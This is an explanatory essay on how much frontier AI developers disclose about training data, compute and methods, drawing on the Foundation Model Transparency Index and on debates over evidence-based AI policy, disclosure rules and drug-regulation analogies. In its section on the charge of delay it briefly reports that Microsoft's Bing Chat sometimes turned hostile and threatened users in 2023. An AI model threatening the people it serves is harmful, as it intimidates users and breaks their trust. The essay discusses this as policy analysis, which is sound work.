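# Transparency About How Frontier AI Systems Are Built, and Why Evidence-Based Policy May Depend on It

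## How frontier AI systems are built and what their makers reveal

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Current examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which consists of a model and the software around it. The handful of companies that build these systems publish a good deal about what the systems can do and the terms on which customers may use them. They publish far less about how they build them, including the architecture, training data, training method and computing power. This has become a public policy issue because governments have begun to write rules for frontier AI, many researchers want those rules to rest on evidence, and the companies that the rules would bind hold much of that evidence.

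How serious the gap is depends on which facts are missing, which is easiest to see by following a system from raw data to release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the fullest count of what companies reveal along the way, scoring 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. A foundation model is any large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the strongest of these, and several of the 13 companies, including IBM, do not compete at that level.

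### From raw data to release

Developers start by collecting data. They copy pages from the public web with programs called crawlers, license archives from publishers, reuse material from their own customers, pay people to write new examples and, increasingly, generate text with existing models. Software then removes duplicates, spam and broken pages, and the developer decides what else to drop (such as personal details or instructions for growing pathogens) and how much weight to give to code, mathematics or languages such as Swahili. Outsiders can infer little of this from the finished product, so only the developer knows what the sources were, in what proportions they were mixed and what the filters removed. Wan and colleagues asked companies for just the five largest sources of each type, but only IBM named its licensed sources, despite years of press reports about such deals. Eight of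 the 13 companies did not disclose the size, languages or subjects of their training data.

Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The weights are just a long list of numbers, but after trillions of tokens they encode grammar, facts and a fair amount of problem-solving. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) is the training compute. The developer knows this figure, which outsiders can sometimes estimate, as well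 as the number of weights, how they connect, how many tokens the model was trained on, and which chips ran for how long.

The developer also knows about the work done before the final run, and that work can account for much of the cost. IBM said its small Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, gave a total of $7–8 million, of which about $6 million went on compute and $1.5 million on research and development. Wan and colleagues infer from these figures that the final run made up about 20% of IBM's cost and 80% of Writer's. Someone who knew only the cost of the final run would have to multiply it by 5 to get IBM's total and by 1.25 to get Writer's, and couldn't tell which multiplier to use.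 No other company in the study disclosed a figure.

A freshly pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may respond with three more, since lists of questions on the web often go on that way. Post-training uses two methods to train it to follow instructions. In training by examples, people or other models write good answers, and the model learns to predict them. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets a task, the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of attempts like the ones that scored well. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks the answer or runs the code. For tone, honesty or refusals, it is commonly another model, which learned from people's judgements or applies written criteria.

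Only the developer can say which tasks it set, what the graders rewarded, what it told the people who wrote or ranked examples, and whether another model supplied some of the training material. These facts affect how later test results should be interpreted. For example, a high chemistry score means something different if the company trained for chemistry directly than if the skill emerged from general training. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which capabilities they had optimised for during post-training. About half described their training stages and the purpose of each, a smaller share than in earlier years.

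Developers test models throughout this process, including checkpoints as well as the finished model. They measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and measure risks by checking, for example, how far the model would help someone attack a computer network. A published score depends on the exact prompts, the number of attempts, the version tested and the overlap between the test questions and the training data. Without knowing the overlap, a reader cannot tell whether the model worked out the answers or recalled them from training. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their models. Two, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests. None reported the overlap. Only four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

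Developers turn a model into a product by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation), classifiers that screen requests and replies, and tools such as web search or a place to run code. They also train safeguards into the model itself. Eight companies in the study listed the safeguards they built in during post-training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published measurements of how well these worked, and none of the three did so in a form that others could reproduce. The public also cannot see how often a filter fails in daily use, or on what kind of request, though a company can see this in its logs.

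Release is often gradual. A company may start with its own staff, then add trusted testers and a small share of customers before opening the system to everyone. It may offer the model through an interface it controls or let people download the weights. What customers get can also change after release, because companies update models and sometimes serve a compressed version that is cheaper to run. In ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, a survey of seven models from 2024, David Robusto calls the result "documentation drift". Anthropic updated its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that year and reported much better benchmark results without detailing what had produced them. Developers began calling the new version Claude 3.6 to tell the two apart.

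### Four kinds of information

Companies withhold four kinds of information about their AI systems, and arguments about "transparency" go wrong when they confuse one kind with another. Techniques are how the developer built the system. Measured behaviour is what the system did in tests. Safety practices are what the company does about risk: who tests the model before release, what result would stop a release, how it guards the weights against theft, and how it reports incidents. Use and impact cover what happens after release, including who uses the system, for what, and with what consequences.

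A single safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons, can involve all four. Its design and training data are techniques. The share of harmful requests that slip past it in a test is measured behaviour. The company's rule against releasing a model until that share falls below some level is a safety practice. The number of ordinary biology students the classifier blocked last month belongs to use and impact. A reader who knows one of these can infer almost nothing about the others.

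The Transparency Index instead sorts its questions by position in the supply chain. Its "upstream" questions cover data, compute and training methods, so they correspond fairly well to techniques, though they also cover labour conditions and energy use. "Model" questions mix techniques with measured behaviour and safety practices. "Downstream" questions cover use, impact and company policies. In 2025, companies satisfied an average of 27% of the upstream questions, 46% of the model questions and 49% of the downstream questions.

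Wan and colleagues attribute some of that pattern to incentives. Benchmark results sell products, and terms of use, which all 13 companies publish, protect a company in court. But a published list of training sources can help a copyright plaintiff, and a published risk assessment can help someone suing over harm. These explanations fit the pattern well, though Wan and colleagues note that incentives common to the whole industry cannot explain the differences between companies. On upstream questions, IBM earned every available point, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

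### Disclosure, access and verification

Outsiders can learn about an AI system through disclosure, access and verification. Disclosure means the developer states a fact about the system, whether to the public, a government or a chosen group. Access means an outsider can examine the system or its records directly. Verification means someone independent of the developer checks whether a disclosed fact is true.

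People often conflate disclosure, access and verification. The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists "transparency and auditability" as one property, which covers both telling people how a system works and letting authorised parties inspect and reconstruct how the developer trained it. Combining them is reasonable as an ideal, but it obscures what companies do, because they can provide one without the others. IBM disclosed its $10 million figure without giving readers access or a way to verify it. An outside tester who works under a confidentiality agreement has access, but the public may learn nothing from the tester's work.

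Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks 13 organisations, describes a shift towards private disclosure, favoured by both voluntary commitments and recent laws. If that is right, the gap between what governments know and what independent researchers know will widen, and a low public transparency score will be a less reliable guide to what a regulator has seen.

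In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Transparency Index, said companies should have outsiders test their models before release. He wants the results published with the testing conditions, such as how much time and what level of access the testers had. Finding no problems after two days with a chat window is weak evidence, considerably weaker than finding none after two months with the model's weights. Readers who see only the result can't tell how thorough the test was.

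Two cases that are hard to classify show why these distinctions are useful. The first is an open-weight model with unpublished data, such as DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, which anyone can download, run, alter and take apart. The second is a long system card that omits the amount of compute used in training. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards; Anthropic published one for Claude 4 and OpenAI published one for o3. The figures below, from Wan and colleagues, show the share of questions on each topic that a company satisfied. Most topics have only four to nine questions, so a single answer can account for a difference of 20 points.

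| Topic | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 4 | o3 | Mean of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 20% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Compute | 44% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Model information | 75% | 25% | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 20% | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| Usage data | 0% | 60% | 20% | 25% |

Because DeepSeek released R1's weights, anyone can open the file and verify the number of weights and the arrangement of the network without relying on the company's word. However, the weights contain no list of the documents used to train the model. DeepSeek gave the size of its training data but not its languages or subjects, so a researcher who wonders whether R1 had seen the answers to a benchmark must infer it from how the model behaves. This is normal for open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases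 and found none that came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. In the same publication, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, which shows that full publication is possible, at least for a developer with no market position to protect.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a substantial amount about the measured behaviour and safety practices of Claude 4 and o3. Both companies tested for risks, described their safeguards, measured how well these worked and named the outside evaluators they had hired. On compute, each company scored zero across nine questions because the information was missing from its system card and everything else it had published. Outsiders cannot work it out from the models themselves, since the weights are closed. The system cards report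 many test results, but neither company released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, so readers have to take most of the numbers on trust.

Overall, Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32. That ranking is misleading for the question of whether policy needs to know about techniques, because DeepSeek disclosed more than Anthropic about how it built its model. Anthropic disclosed more about what it did to make its model safe.

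### How publication narrowed

The companies now at the frontier used to disclose more about their systems. Before 2020, researchers usually published leading AI results in papers that described the architecture, data and training procedure, often with code. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 gave the number of weights and explained how the company had collected web pages for training. ARI cites the paper as evidence that OpenAI released much more technical information when it was still a research laboratory.

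OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, is usually cited as the break with earlier disclosure practice. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) recounts that OpenAI said the report contained "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method. The report left out nearly everything that a technical report would once have contained. Companies that withhold these details commonly say that the information is proprietary, or that releasing it would hurt their market position or endanger the public.

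One company's report could be an exception, so broader counts are more useful. The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Among the notable models of 2020, about as many had open-source training code as had unreleased code. Of 95 models from 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 and made it open source for four. The list is hand-picked, but a change that large is hard to attribute to selection. It accompanied a change in who builds the models. Industry produced 87 of the 95 on its own and academia produced one, and companies don't depend on publishing as professors do.

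The same secrecy has begun to distort the field's statistics. Reported model sizes rose steeply until about 2022, then stayed near one trillion weights for three years. Stanford HAI warns that this plateau probably understates real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing model size, dataset size and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. A policymaker who relied on the reported sizes alone would conclude that models had stopped growing.

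By 2026 the system card has replaced the research paper as the main document of a frontier release. This change has brought gains as well as losses. The papers of 2019 barely covered weapons risks, thresholds for halting a release or protection against theft, because the models gave little reason to discuss them. In 2025, seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored disclosed risk thresholds, and eight described how they secure their weights. An earlier study had found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House better security had published nothing about how they secured their weights. Some of the improvement came because the Index team asked companies for the information.

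But disclosure of safety practices has not grown steadily either. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how reviewers and automated classifiers enforce its usage rules and what happens to repeat offenders, but its o3 system card has far less on the subject. Meta listed the categories of risk it had considered for Llama 2 in a technical report, but for Llama 4 it issued no technical report and disclosed no such list. Disclosure has narrowed most clearly and generally for techniques, while the change for safety practices depends on the company and the year.

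### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The main attempt to measure transparency is the Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. It has 100 indicators, each a question with a written standard for what counts as an answer, such as whether the company discloses the amount of compute used in the model's final training run. A company earns one point or none on each indicator, and its score is the sum. Two researchers score every indicator separately and resolve their differences by discussion. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. The company then sees its scores and can contest them or disclose more, which raised the average total by almost ten points in 2025.

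| Edition | Companies scored | Mean | Range | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | Seven company reports, six by the researchers |

The latest results on the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), are from December 2025, and there is no 2026 edition so far.

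Among the technique indicators, companies scored lowest on the properties of training data, satisfying 15% of those indicators in 2025, followed by 26% for compute, 31% for data acquisition and 38% for basic model information. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run, and only IBM released code that would let others train its model. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic model information, which includes size and architecture. The makers of the models that Epoch AI believes took the most compute disclosed the least about it. Scores were also low in 2023, at 20% for data and 17% for compute. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that outside access to training data was the lowest-scoring topic of all, at 7%.

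The means for the three years are only weak evidence of a rise followed by a collapse, because the method of measurement changed twice. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but in 2023 the researchers searched for public information, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished facts. Companies released new information on 16.6 indicators each, on average, which added 14.2 points to the 2024 mean. These were real disclosures, but the rise partly reflects the effect of asking, since companies had not been invited to submit reports in 2023.

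The indicators also changed in 2025. Of the 100, only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from tightening, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder. Previously, a company could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it optimised for in post-training. A few became easier, because a company can now earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier.

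The share of approached companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies that did not submit one, and those six average 25 points, against 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Reluctant companies may be more secretive, but part of the gap must come from who compiled the reports, because some facts, such as an organisation chart, are almost impossible to find unless the company volunteers them. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 partly because its flagship model had open weights in 2024 and was closed in 2025.

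Comparing the same company's disclosures on the same question gives better evidence of a real decline. Wan and colleagues give several cases. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10²³ FLOP of compute, but in 2025 it disclosed neither figure for the successor. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, then stopped naming one. Meta had disclosed the number and type of chips it used, but later gave only the type and total hours. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower and two, IBM and Writer, scored higher. This evidence supports the conclusion that several large developers became less open about their techniques between 2024 and 2025, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

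Two features of the scoring matter when the Index is used in policy arguments. Every indicator counts the same, so a company earns as much for publishing its organisation chart as for publishing its training compute. The Index also mostly measures disclosure, although a few indicators concern access, such as open weights or research credits. Scorers check whether a company's statement meets the standard for a point, but they do not test whether the statement is true.

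The average also overstates how transparent frontier developers are. It is raised by IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, with 95, 72 and 66 points, which sell mainly to businesses that have their own reasons to ask where a model's data came from. The makers of Claude, Gemini, o3 and Grok average 34 points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points. Wan and colleagues take IBM's result as a sign that companies choose secrecy and are not forced into it by current conditions. That is true to a point, but IBM's disclosures concern a model that cost some $10 million to build and that it advertises on trust and governance. A frontier developer has far more money at stake in its methods and would give its rivals more by publishing them, so IBM's score is poor evidence of how much OpenAI or Google would lose by being as open.

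## What evidence-based AI policy asks for

Evidence-based policy means basing laws and programmes on systematic research into a problem and the ways to address it. Both parties in the United States support the idea, and Congress passed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act in 2018. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, note that the Biden administration issued a memorandum telling agencies to follow the best available science, and that the Trump administration withdrew it but issued its own order on "gold standard science". People disagree about what counts as evidence and how much of it a government needs before it acts.

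### What counts as evidence

Health policy has formal standards for evidence. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people at random to a treatment or a comparison group, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Where a trial is impossible, they observe people without assigning the treatment. Reviewers then rate how much confidence the studies deserve, using the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). In economic policy, officials also accept theory and macroeconomic forecasts as evidence, because nobody can assign interest rates to countries at random.

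Rishi Bommasani of the Transparency Index, who has written much of the literature on evidence-based AI policy, used both fields as examples in his interview with Stanford HAI. AI policy has no established equivalent of GRADE. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) instead defines rigorous evidence broadly, as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, including theory, testing, simulation and observation of a system in use. Most companies' published capability results would still not meet this definition, because outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

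Bommasani also separates producing evidence from synthesising it and from forming a scientific consensus. Research is plentiful, with more than 25,000 submissions in 2025 to NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. But evidence on some basic questions, such as what people use the major models for, remains scarce, largely because the data is in company logs. For synthesis, governments can use the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. For consensus, Bommasani found nothing in AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors settle disagreements by argument rather than by vote. When they cannot agree, they express their uncertainty in fixed terms tied to ranges of probability. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, partly modelled on the IPCC.

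### Marginal risk and the evidence dilemma

Most of this literature recommends that researchers measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, such as a search engine. Suppose that 10 of 100 untrained people could complete some step towards a weapon with a search engine, and that 14 of 100 could with both a search engine and a chatbot. The marginal risk is four percentage points. Someone who tested only the chatbot group would wrongly attribute all 14 successes to AI. The comparison also helps a government decide where to act. If many people succeed without AI, tightening checks on companies that sell biological materials may do more good than restricting the chatbot.

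Some people go further and treat an understanding of marginal risk as a condition for new rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. But researchers can measure marginal risk only for models that already exist. They have to forecast it for the next model, so a government that insists on measurements will always be basing its rules on the previous one.

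Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

California illustrates the problem. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, calling for practices "rooted in science and fact", and asked a group of academics for advice. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out nine months later and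 describes how much had changed since the veto. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The evidence changed within a single legislative cycle, and the new evidence came from the companies. It doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have been a good law, and test results don't show that anyone has been harmed. But California vetoed the bill partly for lack of evidence, and the veto also stopped provisions that would have supplied some by making developers reveal more about their safety practices.

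The California Report also uses the early internet to show how waiting can do harm. Engineers designed its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. By then the design was hard to change, and many of the weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. This example is a good argument for acting early on security, though bad rules can become just as hard to remove.

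### Policies that generate evidence

One way out of the dilemma is to pass rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Bommasani, Arora and 15 other researchers took a step in this direction shortly before the veto with *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). The paper is best known for its condition that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The researchers feared that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also proposed that experts agree in advance on a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People can agree on these responses even if they disagree about whether the conditions will ever arise.

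All 17 signed a fuller programme in the journal *Science* in July 2025, along with three people who had led or drafted the California Report. As Bommasani told Stanford HAI, the aim was for policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that a shortage of it would not paralyse governments. The programme has several parts:

- **Testing before release.** Governments should encourage developers to test models for risks and to bring in outside testers. Both should publish the conditions of the tests, including who paid and whether the testers were free to report bad results.
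- **Disclosure.** Governments should require major companies to reveal more about their safety practices, and to tell the public as well as officials, since journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the ones who discover harm.
- **Monitoring after release.** Governments should collect reports of harm from systems in use, as they do for cyberattacks. Nobody has yet settled which companies must report, what counts as an incident, or who should be told.
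- **Protection for outside researchers.** A safe harbour would shield good-faith testing from account bans and lawsuits.

Two further proposals are about using evidence. The scholars want governments to strengthen defences already known to be inadequate, such as ordinary computer security, because stronger defences would help whether or not AI makes attacks worse. They also want governments to help a divided field work out where it agrees.

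The disclosure proposal mostly covers what companies do to manage risk and what their tests found, with little about techniques. In 2024 the same researchers had listed model size and a summary of training data and methods among the things developers might have to report, though only as a question for further study. By 2025 they had dropped these items. The change may follow from their principle that disclosure should meet an identified need for information, since it is harder to explain how a regulator would use a parameter count than how it would use a safety plan.

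### The charge of delay

Casper and colleagues, writing between those two publications, argued that setting too high a bar for evidence makes evidence harder to get. One reason is that the existing research is a skewed sample. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat, released in February 2023, sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users, the company fixed the problem without publishing an account of the choices behind it. Researchers favour what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly prejudiced statements than about subtler associations that survive training. Past records also contain no examples of unprecedented failures; the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. And AI researchers are an unrepresentative group who come from a few countries and are often funded by industry.

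Disclosure would fill only some of the gaps in the evidence. A law could have required Microsoft to explain Bing Chat, but it could not provide data on a disaster that hasn't happened yet or lead researchers in California to study caste discrimination in India.

The more serious accusation is that industries use calls for evidence to postpone regulation. Casper and colleagues print three quotations urging caution and invite readers to guess their sources. One is from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. The quotations are strikingly similar, but this proves little, since waiting for better evidence is sometimes good advice.

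The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, describes how tobacco companies and an oil industry group played down evidence of harm. Studies in the 1950s tied smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line of warning on each packet. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet playing down the danger.

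Some people who commented on a draft of the California Report objected to the comparison with tobacco, because AI companies publish safety reports and hire outsiders to attack their models, which tobacco companies never did. The report says it does not mean to suggest that the motives match. But AI companies, like tobacco companies, know things about their products that regulators do not. The tobacco case is a strong argument for making companies reveal what they have learned about harm, but a weak one for making them reveal techniques, because epidemiologists linked smoking to cancer by studying smokers and did not need to know how cigarettes were made.

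Casper and colleagues also criticised the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article. Five of them, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of Databricks and Together AI, had company positions that the article did not list. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. This was a failure of disclosure in an article that asked for more transparency, but it does not make the argument wrong. The later *Science* paper lists such ties by name. All five also signed that paper's call for mandatory disclosure, which suggests that they were not trying to delay policy.

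Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four. Comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and those from trade associations about two-thirds more. The researchers say this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they regard those calls as a potential delay tactic.

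The data don't establish that reading, because citation counts don't measure motive and firms may leave the detailed case to their trade associations. The study is more useful as evidence against the theory that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments, although companies can also influence officials by lobbying and testifying to Congress.

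### Process regulation and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues' main contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, including what they must record and report. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, since a mistaken ban may do harm, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because the reports improve the evidence.

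They list 15 objectives for process regulation and compare Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US against them. The table sorts the objectives by the four kinds of information described earlier and shows where each was assessed as fully in place in February 2025.

| Objective | Main kind of information | Fully in place, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Government AI institutes | Measured behaviour | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US |
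| 2. Registration of frontier systems | Depends on the form | China, EU, South Korea |
| 3. Intended behaviour and basic facts such as scale | Techniques, in part | EU |
| 4. Internal risk assessments | Measured behaviour, safety practices | EU, South Korea |
| 5. Independent risk assessments | Measured behaviour | None |
| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | Safety practices | EU |
| 7. Monitoring after release | Use and impact | EU |
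| 8. Security measures | Safety practices | EU |
| 9. Amount, suppliers and location of compute | Techniques | None |
| 10. Shutdown procedures | Safety practices | None |
| 11. Documents open to government, and to the public with redactions | Any of the above | None |
| 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | Any of the above | None |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | Use and impact | China |
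| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | Any | China, EU |
| 15. Incident reports | Use and impact | EU |

Only objectives 3 and 9 directly concern techniques, and they cover scale and compute. Nothing on the list requires a developer to describe its training data or post-training. On compute, the EU had a partial requirement and the US had only a proposal. The country column reflects a single point in time, and Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the US have all since called for further measures to produce evidence and begun to introduce them.

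The distinction is clear for most of the list, but some items are harder to classify. Requiring an independent assessment is a process rule, but it could delay a release for months if there are few qualified assessors. Requiring content to be labeled changes the product itself.

One objection Casper and colleagues answer is that the 15 objectives would burden developers. They reply that paperwork is less of a burden than prohibitions, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. This reply is convincing for safety practices but less so for techniques. Those companies volunteered to assess risks, but the system cards for Claude 4 and o3 left out training compute. Developers worry about what rivals might learn from such details, and simpler paperwork would not address that worry.

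The other objection to reporting rules is that the information could lead to substantive regulation or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept this, but argue that any later rule would come about because the information had persuaded people, and that it is perverse to protect a democratic society from facts about the products it uses. Their argument is convincing about regulation, but lawsuits are more complicated. A company that writes down a danger creates evidence against itself, and lawyers commonly advise engineers not to do so. Casper and colleagues see this as a further reason to make documentation compulsory, because otherwise careful companies are penalized for documenting dangers. They may be right, although a company that expects its documents to be used in court also has a strong incentive to make them vague.

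The two camps are closer than their argument suggests. Bommasani's group never defined "highly committal policy". If the phrase means substantive regulation, both sides want reporting rules now and stronger evidence before prohibitions, and they differ mainly on how strong that evidence must be. Casper and colleagues worry that others will use the same phrase to block reporting rules too, as happened to the disclosure provisions in SB 1047.

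### Trust but verify

The California Report tries to put this common ground into practice through the principle of "trust but verify," under which the state should draw on developers' knowledge of their own systems and have independent people check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that evidence includes more than past harm, and that simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons can all inform a decision. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do terrible damage.

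They say companies should tell the public more about how they acquire data, manage risks, secure their models, and test them before release, and about how people use the models. Of these five subjects, only data acquisition is a technique. Knowing where data came from could reveal an exclusive licence that shuts out competitors, images of child abuse in a training set, an opening for someone to poison the data, or the use of work without its owner's consent.

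Verification would come from outside evaluators, whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Several commenters on the draft warned that outside evaluation is immature and lacks agreed standards. Even good evaluators would find some claims much easier to check than others. The California Report notes that outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk test, but that checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources, and that the size of the training data may be impossible to observe. "Trust but verify" is therefore hardest to apply to techniques, because a government may be unable to check the figures it demands.

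## The argument that policy needs knowledge of techniques

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some policy decisions turn on facts about how developers build their systems.
2. Outsiders cannot recover those facts well enough by testing released models or making estimates.
3. A company's statements are weak evidence if nobody independent can check them.

So, for those decisions, someone independent of the company must be able to see the techniques.

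A regulator sworn to secrecy could see the techniques, so the argument does not require publishing them. It also applies only to decisions for which all three premises hold. A government does not need the training records, for example, if a new test would settle the matter.

In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues made the broader claim that understanding how developers build models, what the models can do and how people use them is "essential for effective governance". They then cited scores from the 2024 Transparency Index, including an average of 34% for training data. These scores show that outsiders lack this knowledge, but they don't show that governments need it.

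### Regulating outcomes instead

Many people would rather regulate what AI systems do and how people use them than how developers build them. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whatever software ranked them, and a court can look at who got interviews. Knowing how the developer trained the software might not help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can correct for a skewed dataset by giving under-represented groups more weight during training. A representative dataset is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, and a regulator who wants fair treatment does better to test for it directly.

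*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026), a paper submitted to NeurIPS, makes a similar point about decisions to deploy a system. It accepts that knowledge of a model's inner workings can be important evidence, but rejects the demand that such evidence be decisive. Knowing how a system solves a task does not show that anyone has set proper limits on its use, monitors it or is accountable for it. A hospital, for example, could understand a diagnostic model perfectly and still let untrained staff rely on it.

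People who favour regulating outcomes often point to medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody knows exactly how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve such a drug because trials show that patients who take it do better than patients who don't. They argue that good test results should likewise be enough for AI.

But this comparison confuses a drug's mechanism, or how it acts in the body, with its manufacture. The closest AI equivalent of the mechanism is the reason a given set of weights produces a given answer, which developers often can't explain either. Techniques are more like the drug's recipe and factory, and medicine regulators look closely at both.

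| Information about a medicine | Closest AI equivalent | Does the FDA require it for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| How the drug acts in the body | Why the weights produce a given answer | No |
| Ingredients, manufacturing process and quality controls | Training data, training method and compute | Yes, mostly in confidence |
| Trial plans and data on individual patients | Test prompts, number of attempts and full outputs | Yes |
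| Conditions the drug is meant to treat | Intended uses | Yes |

The blood thinner heparin shows why testing the finished product may not be enough. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated heparin passed the standard purity tests because the contaminant closely resembled the drug. Investigators linked the contaminated drug to dozens of deaths. The FDA had not inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the active ingredient, and chemists identified the contaminant only after patients' reactions prompted them to look for it.

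Drugs differ from AI models in ways that both weaken and strengthen the case for inspection. Regulators inspect drug factories partly because one batch can differ from the next, whereas copies of a model's weights are identical, so inspection is less valuable for AI. But trials are better evidence about a drug than tests are about a general-purpose model. The FDA approves a drug for named conditions, and the people in the trials at least roughly resemble the people who will take it. Customers use a general-purpose model for so many purposes that tests can cover only a small part of them. Overall, the practice of medicine regulators supports showing techniques to a regulator in confidence, but not the idea that regulators can ignore them.

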